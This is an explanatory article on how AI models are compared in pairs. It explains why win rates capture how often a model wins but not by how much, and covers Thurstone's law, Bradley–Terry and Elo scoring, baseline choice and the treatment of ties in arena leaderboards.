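# Measuring how much better one AI model is than another, beyond win rates

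## How AI models are compared in pairs

A language model is an AI system that answers written requests, many of which have no single correct answer. A program can't check a letter of condolence the way it checks a sum, because many different letters would do, some better than others. So evaluators often show a judge two models' answers to the same request and ask which is better. They repeat this hundreds or even millions of times, add up the verdicts and publish a ranking. Companies use such rankings to choose models, and developers watch user ratings for signs that a new release has gone wrong, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

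Readers of a ranking usually want to know how much better the top model is than the one below it or a cheaper one, but a single verdict records only which answer won.

### One vote, from prompt to ranking

The best-known pairwise comparisons take place on Arena, a public website that the research group LMSYS opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, such as a request for a polite note to a noisy neighbour, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The site names the models only after the visitor votes for one of the answers (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). In the version that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes, visitors could also vote for a tie or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until they could pick a winner. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the visitor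 cast it before seeing the names. This rule is meant to keep a model's reputation from influencing votes.

The comparison involving the neighbour's note is one of millions. Arenas also call each comparison a battle. On 22 November 2026, Arena's leaderboard for text chat listed 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

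Arena calculates those scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one number, chosen to fit all the wins and losses at once. It does not use a plain share of wins, which would be unfair because the models face different opponents. The 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, and a model that Arena retired early was never compared with those added later. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, explains that Arena also draws new and leading models more often than others and corrects for this when it calculates the scores. The policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the table.

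An arena, then, has many models, many opponents for each of them, and human voters who bring their own prompts.

### Replacing the voter with a model

Human votes are too slow to collect for a developer who wants to test forty trial versions of a model in a week. The usual substitute is a judge benchmark, which has a fixed set of prompts, a judge model (a language model that does the comparing in place of a person) and usually a baseline (one fixed model that every tested model is compared against). Two prominent examples are AlpacaEval, with 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, with 500 in its original version. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, put the benchmark's cost at about $20 per model tested. For Chatbot Arena, it listed more than 10,000 prompts per model and described the cost only as "very high".

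*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes a run that compared GPT-4.1 mini, the model under test, with a baseline, o3-mini. The default judge model was GPT-4.1, and all three models are from OpenAI. The prompts were 253 coding tasks and 247 mathematics problems. For each one, the judge received the prompt and both answers, with instructions to work out its own answer first and then compare the two on helpfulness, relevance, errors and similar points. Under Arena-Hard, the judge gives its verdict on a five-step scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order, because judge models tend to favour an answer for its position, so 500 prompts yield 1,000 judgments.

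Comparing every model with a single baseline is a way to save money. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. Comparing every model with every other took 173,250 comparisons per judge model, while comparing them all with one baseline took 16,500.

Comparing each model only with a baseline saves comparisons, but the ranking then depends partly on which baseline is used. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a judge model can prefer A's answer to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. When they changed the baseline, some models changed places in the ranking. A baseline can also be too strong. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, it beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so those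 prompts couldn't help rank the other models.

One judge benchmark, GDPval-AA, schedules its matches as an arena does. Run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it has 220 fixed tasks and a panel of three judge models, but it compares the tested models with one another and increasingly pairs those with similar ratings, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

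*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judge models can substitute for human voters by comparing the verdicts of several judge models with human votes on the same answers. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judge models reached 0.17, close to the 0.2 that the researchers reached when they judged 200 prompts by hand. The votes mostly concerned strong models of similar quality, which are hard to tell apart. A single verdict between two such models is a weak signal, whether it comes from a person or a judge model, so both the arena and the judge benchmark rely on collecting many verdicts.

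### The win rate

With one fixed opponent, the simplest summary of all these verdicts is the win rate:

win rate = (wins + half the ties) / all comparisons

Say a model wins 260 comparisons against the baseline, ties 60 and loses 180. Its win rate is (260 + 30) / 500, or 58%. A model that the judge considers exactly as good as the baseline would get 50%. The win rate means little unless the baseline is named, because 58% is a greater achievement against a strong baseline than against a weak one. The formula also has no separate term for a verdict of "both are bad".

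Another 500 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different win rate, so careful evaluators also publish a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured win rate that allows for chance in which prompts and judgments were sampled. If evaluators repeated the whole comparison many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true win rate.

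In the example, the interval runs from about 54% to 62%. It excludes 50%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to luck. But the interval accounts only for luck. A judge model biased toward long answers would push every sample in the same direction without widening the interval.

Intervals matter most near the top of a table, where the models are close. Arena uses them to work out the best and worst rank each model could have, and regards two models as tied if those ranges overlap. Judge benchmarks have fewer comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate how many prompts a benchmark needs when it ranks models by their results against a shared baseline. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, detecting that lead reliably would take about 1,140 prompts with a typical baseline, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard's second version.

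### Why pairs, and not marks out of ten

Chiang and colleagues had judges compare two answers rather than mark each one. Although marking would seem more direct, they saw no way to make so many different users apply the same standard. One person might give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 9, but most people can still say which of two answers they prefer.

The theory behind this dates to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone asked in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to measure things for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. A person who compares the same two specimens on different days sometimes gives different verdicts, and Thurstone used this inconsistency as the basis for measurement.

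His reasoning went like this. Each look at a specimen produces an impression of how good it is, and the impressions vary around a usual value. When two specimens are far apart in quality, the impressions hardly overlap and the better one wins nearly every time. When the two are close, the impressions overlap a lot and the verdicts split. The proportion of verdicts therefore carries information about the distance. In the simplest version of the law, where impressions of every specimen vary by the same amount,

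distance = √2 × z

where z is the point on a normal curve (the bell curve) that has the observed proportion of verdicts below it. The unit is the spread of the impressions themselves. A 50–50 split means a distance of zero, 76% means about one unit and 92% about two. Nobody had to give a mark, and yet the specimens end up on a scale.

Arena's own records provide the best current evidence that choices between pairs of models stay stable while absolute verdicts drift. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. A vote of "Both are bad" is an absolute verdict because it measures the answers against the voter's own standard. The share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same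 voters also became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise. People had raised their standards as AI improved. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, the period with most of the data.

The case for comparing answers in pairs is less clear when the judge is itself a model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that separate scores tied for 67% of answer pairs, and that asking for a direct comparison recovered differences the scores had hidden. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant features planted in an answer reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of absolute scores.

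### Frequency, certainty and margin

A win rate measures how often one AI model beats another, but not by how much. For example, two housemates leave home together each morning for the same office, one by bike and the other by bus. On nine days out of ten the cyclist arrives about a minute earlier, but on the tenth she has a puncture and arrives forty minutes later. A tally of who arrived first favours the cyclist nine to one, although on average she arrives about three minutes later than the bus passenger.

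The tally gives the frequency, and the cyclist wins 90% of the time. The margin is the number of minutes between them. Over the ten days, the bus is faster by an average of about three minutes a day, so anyone who chooses how to travel from the tally alone chooses the option that is slower on average. Certainty describes the colleague's judgement, and it depends on where the colleague sits. The colleague is sure of the order from a desk by the door, even when the gap is a minute, but from the far end of the room is guessing on most days and is sure only on the day of the puncture.

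When a judge compares two models' answers, three quantities matter, and one can be high while another is low. Frequency is how often judges prefer one model's answers to the other's. Certainty is how sure a judge is about one comparison, and margin is how much the two answers differ in quality or harm. If two answers are identical except for one spelling mistake, any judge can be nearly certain which is better, but the margin is tiny. The margin can also be large when the typical judge is unsure. For example, two long answers about medication might differ in one dose that only a pharmacist would question, and the wrong dose could put someone in hospital.

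A win rate measures only how often one model beats another. Thurstone's law converts that frequency into a kind of distance, but Thurstone showed that this step can easily fail. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), he imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, where judges disagree more about the quality of B than of A, and more again about C. In his example, 71% of judges prefer B to A and 71% prefer C to B, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. The percentages match because the extra disagreement about C offsets the larger gap. Equal frequencies imply equal distances only when all the specimens are equally hard to judge. Thurstone thought that a fair assumption for metal weights but an unlikely one for English compositions, which are closer to what language models produce.

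Judge models can pick a winner between two answers that they score almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers on a ten-point scale, and the scores for the two answers to a question differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively. Both models still picked winners when asked to compare the answers directly, but on many of the questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed when the comparison was repeated. Each of those verdicts would count as a full win in a win rate.

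Much of the dispute over pairwise rankings comes from treating how often a model wins as a measure of how much better it is. A 70% win rate over last year's model may reflect a large improvement, many small stylistic preferences, or large gains on some prompts and serious failures on others. In Arena-Hard, the judge model marks each win as slight or clear, but the win rate counts both as 1.

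## What a win rate leaves out, and the case for using it

Suppose a judge scores three models' answers to the same ten prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and a point is worth the same on every prompt.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Model B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.9 |
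| Model C | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |

Model A beats model B by one point on six of ten prompts and loses by one point on the other four, so its win rate is 60% and its average lead is 0.2 points. Against model C, A also wins six prompts by one point, but it loses the other four by five points each. Its win rate is still 60%, but its average score is 1.4 points lower than C's.

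Anyone who saw only the win rates would think B and C were equally good, even though C is the best of the three by a wide margin. Using 10,000 prompts in the same proportions wouldn't correct the mistake, because both win rates would still be 60%, only with narrower confidence intervals. In a safety test, many slight wins could outweigh a few severe failures in the same way.

The 60% still correctly measures something narrower, the chance that a user who sends one of the ten prompts at random gets a better answer from A than from C. To conclude that C is the better model, an evaluator has to care about the size of the differences and have a scale on which a point means the same thing for every prompt. The example assumes such a scale, but evaluators of real models seldom have one.

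### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that collecting more votes cannot show how much better one response is than another. They point out that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every vote, though the medical correction matters far more.

The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. For example, the first model may be better on a medical question and the second on a request for a limerick. A hospital cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model overall, while a greeting-card company cares more about the limerick and prefers the second. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they cast identical votes. Any method that uses only votes must therefore recommend the same model to both, which will be wrong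 for one of them. More votes on the same prompts don't help, because the hospital and the company would still vote the same way.

Whitfill and Slocum used a method from economics to get the missing information. They hired five people to look at pairs of answers and state the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, though no one actually paid. The labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, taken from Chatbot Arena and from a set of conversations published by the AI company Anthropic, and reported that it took 6–10% longer than picking a winner. The label was 6.34 for a full answer about data structures paired with a bare error message, and 0.13 for the more formal of two accurate explanations of "nuclear family".

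The next step was to test whether the amounts help to identify the model that people want. Whitfill and Slocum took pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. The labeller also picked a winner and named an amount for each prompt. One training method then used only the winners and another used the amounts, and each produced a blend of the two models. A method succeeded if its blend leaned toward the model that the labeller preferred. Over 401 trials, the method that used amounts succeeded 90.3% of the time and the method that used winners 83.3%. They disagreed in 48 trials, where the success rates were 91.7% and 33.3%. (Those add up to more than 100% because both methods got credit when the labeller liked the two models equally.)

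So votes alone were enough in most trials, and the amounts mattered in the minority where the two methods gave different results. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the size of the gap may be overstated. Labellers also agreed with one another on only about 67% of a small set of shared examples, which is another reason for some caution about the gap.

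A larger training run distinguished frequency from margin more directly. Whitfill and Slocum trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, once on winners and once on amounts, and tested both versions on held-out pairs. The version trained on winners favoured the answer people preferred 51.1% of the time, and the version trained on amounts did so 51.6% of the time. When each pair counted in proportion to its stated amount, the figures were 52.8% and 56.7%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the version trained on winners was ahead, 66.7% to 55.6%. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but the pattern matches the ten-prompt table, with similar frequencies and different margins.

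### When voters want different things

The hospital in the proof is a single customer with a single set of priorities. An arena pools the votes of many thousands of people, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study what pooling does to the average user. They give each user a utility for each answer, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the answer is worth to that user. Users mostly vote for the answer with the higher utility, but they sometimes slip:

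chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (utility of X − utility of Y)))

The number β sets how reliably users choose the option they value more. With β = 5, a user for whom X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0 chooses X 99% of the time. If X is worth only 0.1 more than Y, the user chooses X 62% of the time.

Under this model, as in Thurstone's law, how often a voter picks the answer they like less indicates how strongly they prefer the other. If one user could judge the same pair a thousand times, with a fresh mind each time, about 620 votes for X would indicate a gap of 0.1, and about 993 would indicate a gap of 1. Perfectly reliable voters would give less information because, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, someone who always picks the better answer, however slight the difference, doesn't reveal how strongly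 they prefer it.

A win rate can mislead when many different people vote once each. Suppose 100 users compare X and Y. Twenty get a utility of 1 from X and nothing from Y, while the other eighty get 0.1 from Y and nothing from X. X gets about 20 votes from the first group and about 30 from the second, who vote for X by mistake 38% of the time, so the models tie. Yet X's average utility is 0.20 and Y's is 0.08. If only fifteen users preferred X and the other 85 preferred Y, X would lose with 47% of the vote, even though its average utility would still be nearly twice Y's.

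Strong preferences count for too little here because a group's vote can move at most 50 percentage points from an even split. The enthusiasts' preference is ten times as strong as everyone else's, but it moves their vote only about four times as far (49 points against 12). More voters wouldn't help, because a tie in this divided population looks the same as a tie among people who don't care either way, and with one vote per person nobody can tell which votes came from enthusiasts.

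Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion: the average utility of the best available choice divided by the average utility of the choice that the votes lead to. When there are many options and each user votes once, they prove that no way of counting the votes can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

That is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5. For a ranking calculated the way Arena's is, their guarantee is weaker. It is the square of that expression, about 6.4 for β = 5. Even that guarantee holds only if a site draws the two models in each battle independently. They show that the distortion has no limit for some other ways of drawing pairs. This worries them because Arena draws new and leading models more often. Arena corrects for this, which may reduce the problem.

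These are worst cases, and nobody has measured the distortion on Arena. Brodkey and colleagues found a milder distortion in a setting where the true ratings are known. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one vote per person, and compared the result with ratings they had held back. A method that ignored differences between groups of drinkers had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. A method that used group membership, and could choose a different coffee for each group, cut it to 1.08. People who share a favourite lose little when their votes are counted separately, which is a reason to publish separate win rates for, say, programmers and novelists.

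Another remedy is to ask each person more than once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repeats a ranking by average utility needs for each user and task. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, so halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. One method in the paper asks most users once or twice and a few users many times. In simulations, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 votes per user and task.

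Arenas don't usually collect repeated votes from one person on the same comparison. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and those votes were not repeats of one comparison. The mathematics also treats every repeat as an independent judgment. A person who sees the same two answers again will probably remember the earlier choice and repeat it, in which case the second vote adds no information.

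### The theorem in favour of win rates

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that when evaluators can't collect amounts or repeated votes, the only score they can defend is a form of win rate.

The paper sets two requirements for a score. First, the score must respect preferences. If there is only one prompt and each model has only one possible answer, a model's score must rise with the chance that the judge prefers its answer. Second, the score must respect prevalence, which is how common each prompt and each answer is. If 70% of the prompts are about coding and 30% are about cooking, the overall score must be 70% of the coding score plus 30% of the cooking score. The same rule applies to the possible answers from the model and its opponent.

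Together these leave very little room. Any evaluation is a mixture of single cases, each with one prompt, one answer from the model and one from its opponent. Respect for prevalence makes the total a weighted average of the single cases. Respect for preferences makes the score in each case a rising function of p, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The result is

score = average of h(p)

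where h is any function that rises with p. If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that every other kind of score breaks one of the requirements. It might reward a model for answers that judges reject, or give an answer that the model almost never produces the same weight as its usual ones.

The theorem holds, but the win rate still can't distinguish B from C in the ten-prompt example. Suppose the judge is certain on every prompt, so that p is 1 whenever A wins and 0 whenever it loses. A's score is then 0.6 × h(1) + 0.4 × h(0) against both B and C, whatever h is, so no score that meets the requirements can separate the two opponents. Whitfill and Slocum reached the same limit from a different starting point, and their result is compatible with the theorem. Someone who has only votes should report a form of win rate, but the theorem doesn't apply if they can also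 find out how large the differences are, because Zhang and Ranganath confine it to evaluation "based on preference data alone".

Evaluators choose the prompts and can give important ones more weight. This works when the importance belongs to the prompt itself, as with the hospital's medical questions, but not when it depends on the answers. If prompts 7 to 10 counted five times as much as the others, A's win rate against C would fall to 23%, which fits C's large lead. But A's win rate against B would also fall to 23%, even though A is slightly better than B.

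The theorem also leaves the choice of h open, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose a judge prefers model D to a baseline with probability 0.70 on every prompt, and prefers model E to the same baseline with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.40 on the rest. D has the higher ordinary win rate, 70% against 69.5%. But if h is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), E has the higher average, 2.1 against 0.85, because log-odds stretch the differences near 0 and 1. Zhang and Ranganath's requirements allow both rankings.

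For the 100 users who compared X and Y, log-odds are the right choice. If we treat each user as part of the prompt, the average log-odds in favour of X are 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is β times X's average advantage of 0.12. So one member of the win-rate family recovers average utility, as long as users vote the way Gölz and colleagues assume and the evaluator knows each user's own probability. The evaluator can't learn that probability from a single vote, which is either 0 or 1.

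The ordinary win rate also has a more practical advantage: no single comparison can count for more than one win, whereas an average margin can depend heavily on a few extreme values. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) draws this contrast between statistics that record only the direction of a preference and averages of its size. By Li's formula, 738 independent comparisons are enough to estimate a frequency to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If margins can run from −10 to +10, the same 738 comparisons are guaranteed to estimate the average only to within 1 point at that confidence, which is five times A's lead over B. Real margins usually vary less than this conservative formula allows for. Still, a margin has to add enough information to justify its extra noise, and judges can often pick a winner more reliably than they can grade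 answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, direct comparison found the better answer in 78.5% of the pairs where separate scores had tied.

### The opponent is part of the number

Zhang and Ranganath's formula defines a win rate against a stated opponent. Changing the opponent can change the ranking, as it does for the three models in the ten-prompt example. C ties B on six prompts and beats it on four, which gives C a 70% win rate against B.

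| Baseline | Win rates against it |
|---|---|
| A | B 40%, C 40% |
| B | C 70%, A 60% |
| C | A 60%, B 30% |

With A as the baseline, B and C look equally good. With B as the baseline, C is ahead of A. With C as the baseline, A beats C and ranks first. The judge in this table is consistent on every prompt, and the order changes only because the models do well on different prompts.

Real judge models introduce further contradictions. Xu and colleagues used the AlpacaEval prompts to count how often a judge's three verdicts on three models did not fit any ranking. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were contradictory on 4% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% however far apart the models were. Much of the inconsistency came from the order in which the answers were shown. Swapping the answers changed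 at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes circular even on prompts where the order made no difference. Both judge models date from 2023, and the gap between them suggests that stronger judges produce fewer contradictions.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models judged by GPT-4-Turbo when they averaged over all the prompts, but milder inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, and GPT-4o split their comparisons with each other evenly, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons against Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4-Turbo won 72%. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings.

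Xu and colleagues blame the judge's contradictions and propose a round robin, in which every model meets every other. With both methods corrected for answer length, their ranking matched Arena's human ranking slightly better than AlpacaEval's did, with a rank correlation of 96.4% against 95.0%. A round robin removes the need to choose a baseline, but it still ignores how much better one answer is than another. In the ten-prompt example, A would finish first with an average win rate of 60% to C's 55%, even though C's answers score 1.4 points higher on average.

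When comparing every pair of models is too expensive, the choice of baseline matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 models once against each possible baseline and compared each ranking with the one from all pairs. They used Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge model, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B gave the ranking closest to the all-pairs one, at 0.957. The strongest model, o3, gave the least accurate ranking, at 0.818, and the weak Llama 4 Maverick did nearly as badly. A baseline that beats or loses to almost every other model wastes prompts, because fewer of them separate the models being ranked. On average, a prompt separated two models 61% of the time with o3-mini as the baseline, and 45% of the time with o3.

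The choice of baseline affects the results as much as the choice of judge model, to which evaluators give much more thought. Across five judge models, moving from the worst baseline to the best raised agreement with Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31. Moving from the worst judge model to the best, with all pairs compared, raised it by 0.18.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a statistical test needs fewer prompts when it accounts for the size of each win. A test that uses Arena-Hard's "slight" and "clear" marks needs about 930 prompts to detect a 55% lead, compared with about 1,140 for one that uses only the direction. Recording the size of each win is therefore useful even if the only goal is a ranking.

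They advise evaluators to avoid a shared baseline where they can. With three models, comparing every pair takes no more judgments than comparing all three with an outside baseline. A developer who wants to know whether a new method improves on an old one should compare the two directly. A leaderboard that does need a baseline should choose a mid-ranked model and try it on a small sample first, since ten prompts were enough to identify the least useful baselines. As stronger models join, however, a well-chosen baseline becomes a weak one, and win rates measured against its replacement can't be compared with the earlier ones.

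## How Bradley–Terry and Elo scores turn wins into distances

The difference between two models' Bradley–Terry scores predicts how often one beats the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the method in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out for tournaments in the 1920s.

### From wins to scores

If model i has the score s_i and model j has the score s_j, then

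chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang used the same curve for one person choosing between two answers, while here it covers all voters and prompts together. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that scores 1 higher than its opponent has a 73% chance. The odds that model i beats model j are e^(s_i − s_j) to 1, so the difference between their scores is the log-odds of a win for model i.

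Differences between scores add, so odds multiply. Suppose there are three models called Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ash beats Birch in 60 of 100 comparisons (odds of 1.5 to 1), and Birch beats Cedar in 70 of 100 (odds of 2.33 to 1). Even if Ash and Cedar are never compared, the method predicts odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance that Ash wins. Arena can therefore rank two models that no visitor has seen side by side.

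Suppose Ash and Cedar do meet, and Ash wins 70 of 100 comparisons instead of the predicted 78. No three scores can reproduce 60%, 70% and 70% together. The method then picks the scores under which the observed results were most probable. It multiplies the predicted chances of all the results to get the likelihood, and looks for the scores that make it as large as possible. In practice, computers maximise its logarithm:

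log-likelihood = sum over all comparisons of [y × ln P + (1 − y) × ln(1 − P)]

P is the predicted chance that the first model wins, and y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. For these 300 comparisons, the best scores imply that Ash beats Birch 57% of the time, Birch beats Cedar 67% of the time and Ash beats Cedar 73% of the time. Each prediction is about three points off, but in a plain Bradley–Terry fit every model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Ash, for example, won 130 comparisons, and 57 + 73 = 130. If all the models face the same opponents equally often, the ranking is therefore the same as a ranking by number of wins. The order can differ only when some models have had harder opponents than others.

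### The Elo scale

Arena converts the scores to the scale that chess players use, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The conversion multiplies each score by 400 / ln 10, which is about 174, and adds a constant. The constant is 1,000 in the Arena code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces. On this scale,

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the first model's lead in points. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the conversion "purely cosmetic", since it leaves every prediction unchanged.

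| Lead in points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 1.04 to 1 | 51.0% |
| 20 | 1.12 to 1 | 52.9% |
| 45 | 1.30 to 1 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 186 | 2.92 to 1 | 74.5% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |

The last column gives the expected score, which is the predicted win rate with a tie counted as half a win. A 76% win rate also corresponds to about one unit on Thurstone's scale, so one of his units is roughly 200 Elo points. His normal curve and the Bradley–Terry curve differ noticeably only for very lopsided pairs.

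### Game by game, or all at once

The original Elo system adjusts both players' ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single game can move a rating. The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose Ash and Birch both start at 1,000, with K = 32, and win ten games each. If Ash wins the first ten and Birch the last ten, Birch finishes 130 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 68% of their games. If Birch wins the first ten and Ash the last ten, Ash finishes 130 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores in both cases.

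Giving recent games extra weight makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but most AI models don't change after release. Arena still began with the sequential system. Chiang and colleagues found the ratings too unstable and looked for a K that would steady them while still letting new models climb. They settled on replaying the votes in 1,000 random orders, which steadied the scores but made the confidence intervals too wide. In December 2023 they switched to a single Bradley–Terry fit. Chess had needed sequential updates because ratings had to be updated around the world without a central record, but Arena already held every vote.

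A single fit assumes that each model stays the same, but companies sometimes change a hosted model without notice. So when Arena switched to a single fit, it began listing dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which implies an expected score of 57% for the March version against the June one. Chiang and colleagues couldn't rule out that the voters or the opponents had changed between the two periods, so they put the March version back on the site to collect new votes.

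Sequential updating is still useful when conditions change. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the resulting score as one that never converges, which lets it follow a shifting stream of comparisons but keeps it from settling on a true value.

Arena's current fit includes other terms besides the models' scores. Since May 2026, the text ranking has included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in these votes: users favour the answer on the left, and a model has an advantage if it comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena adds a term for each bias to the log-odds and estimates its size together with the scores. It treats length and formatting similarly, so the published scores already estimate how models would do with some influences removed.

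### What a tie is worth

The formula for the likelihood has no place for a tie, so Arena counts one as half a win and half a loss, which means setting y to ½. (The same formula accepts any y between 0 and 1, including a judge model's probability.)

Counting ties as half wins can shrink a gap considerably. Suppose a model wins 200 comparisons, ties 700 and loses 100. Its win rate is then 55%, which gives it a lead of 35 Elo points. If the evaluator drops the ties, the model wins two thirds of the remaining comparisons and leads by 120 points. Both leads are correct, but the first covers all the prompts and the second covers only those on which voters preferred one answer.

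The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a way to keep both facts in 1970. His version of the method predicts three outcomes in the proportions

win : tie : loss = e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

where d is the difference between the scores and ν sets how readily voters call a tie. In the example, d is 0.69, which is 120 points, and ν is 4.95. If the same two models had tied only 100 times, d would be unchanged and ν would fall to 0.71. The older Rao–Kupper model instead assumes that a voter calls a tie whenever the perceived difference falls below some threshold. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, extended these models by letting the tendency to tie vary from one pair of models to another, and the extended version fitted Arena's votes better.

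On Arena's text leaderboard, the treatment of ties changes the distances between models more than their order. In mid-November 2026, with ties counted as half wins, the leader scored 1,526 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 44 points behind in 28th place. With ties excluded, GLM 5.3 was 59 points behind in 30th place. The gap between the leader and an older model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, grew from 249 points to 356. Anyone who quotes an Elo gap as a measure of how much better one model is should therefore say how ties were treated.

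A change in the voting page can therefore also stretch the scale. In every vote that Arena added in May 2026, the user chose one answer, because Arena discards the cases where the user skips the vote. Under the half-win rule, a larger share of such votes should push models' scores further apart even if the models and the voters' tastes stay the same. Arena warned only that scores might "shift slightly".

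### The tables of November 2026

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, gives scores and confidence intervals for the two Google models that led the text table on 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,527 ±10 from 4,262 votes, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 1,520 ±5 from 27,193.

A seven-point lead implies an expected score of 51.0%, so in 100 comparisons between the two Google models, Carbon would win about 51 and Argon 49, counting each tie as half a win for both. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about −4 to +18 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 49% to 53% for Carbon. Four days earlier, Arena had put the gap at five points.

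The width of these intervals depends mostly on the number of votes. When the odds are close to even, a model's score after n votes is accurate to within about 680/√n points, or about ±10 points for Carbon, which has 4,262 votes. A seven-point lead means the better model wins 51 comparisons in 100. By the 680/√n rule, each of the two models would need about 19,000 votes before a lead that small was unlikely to be luck.

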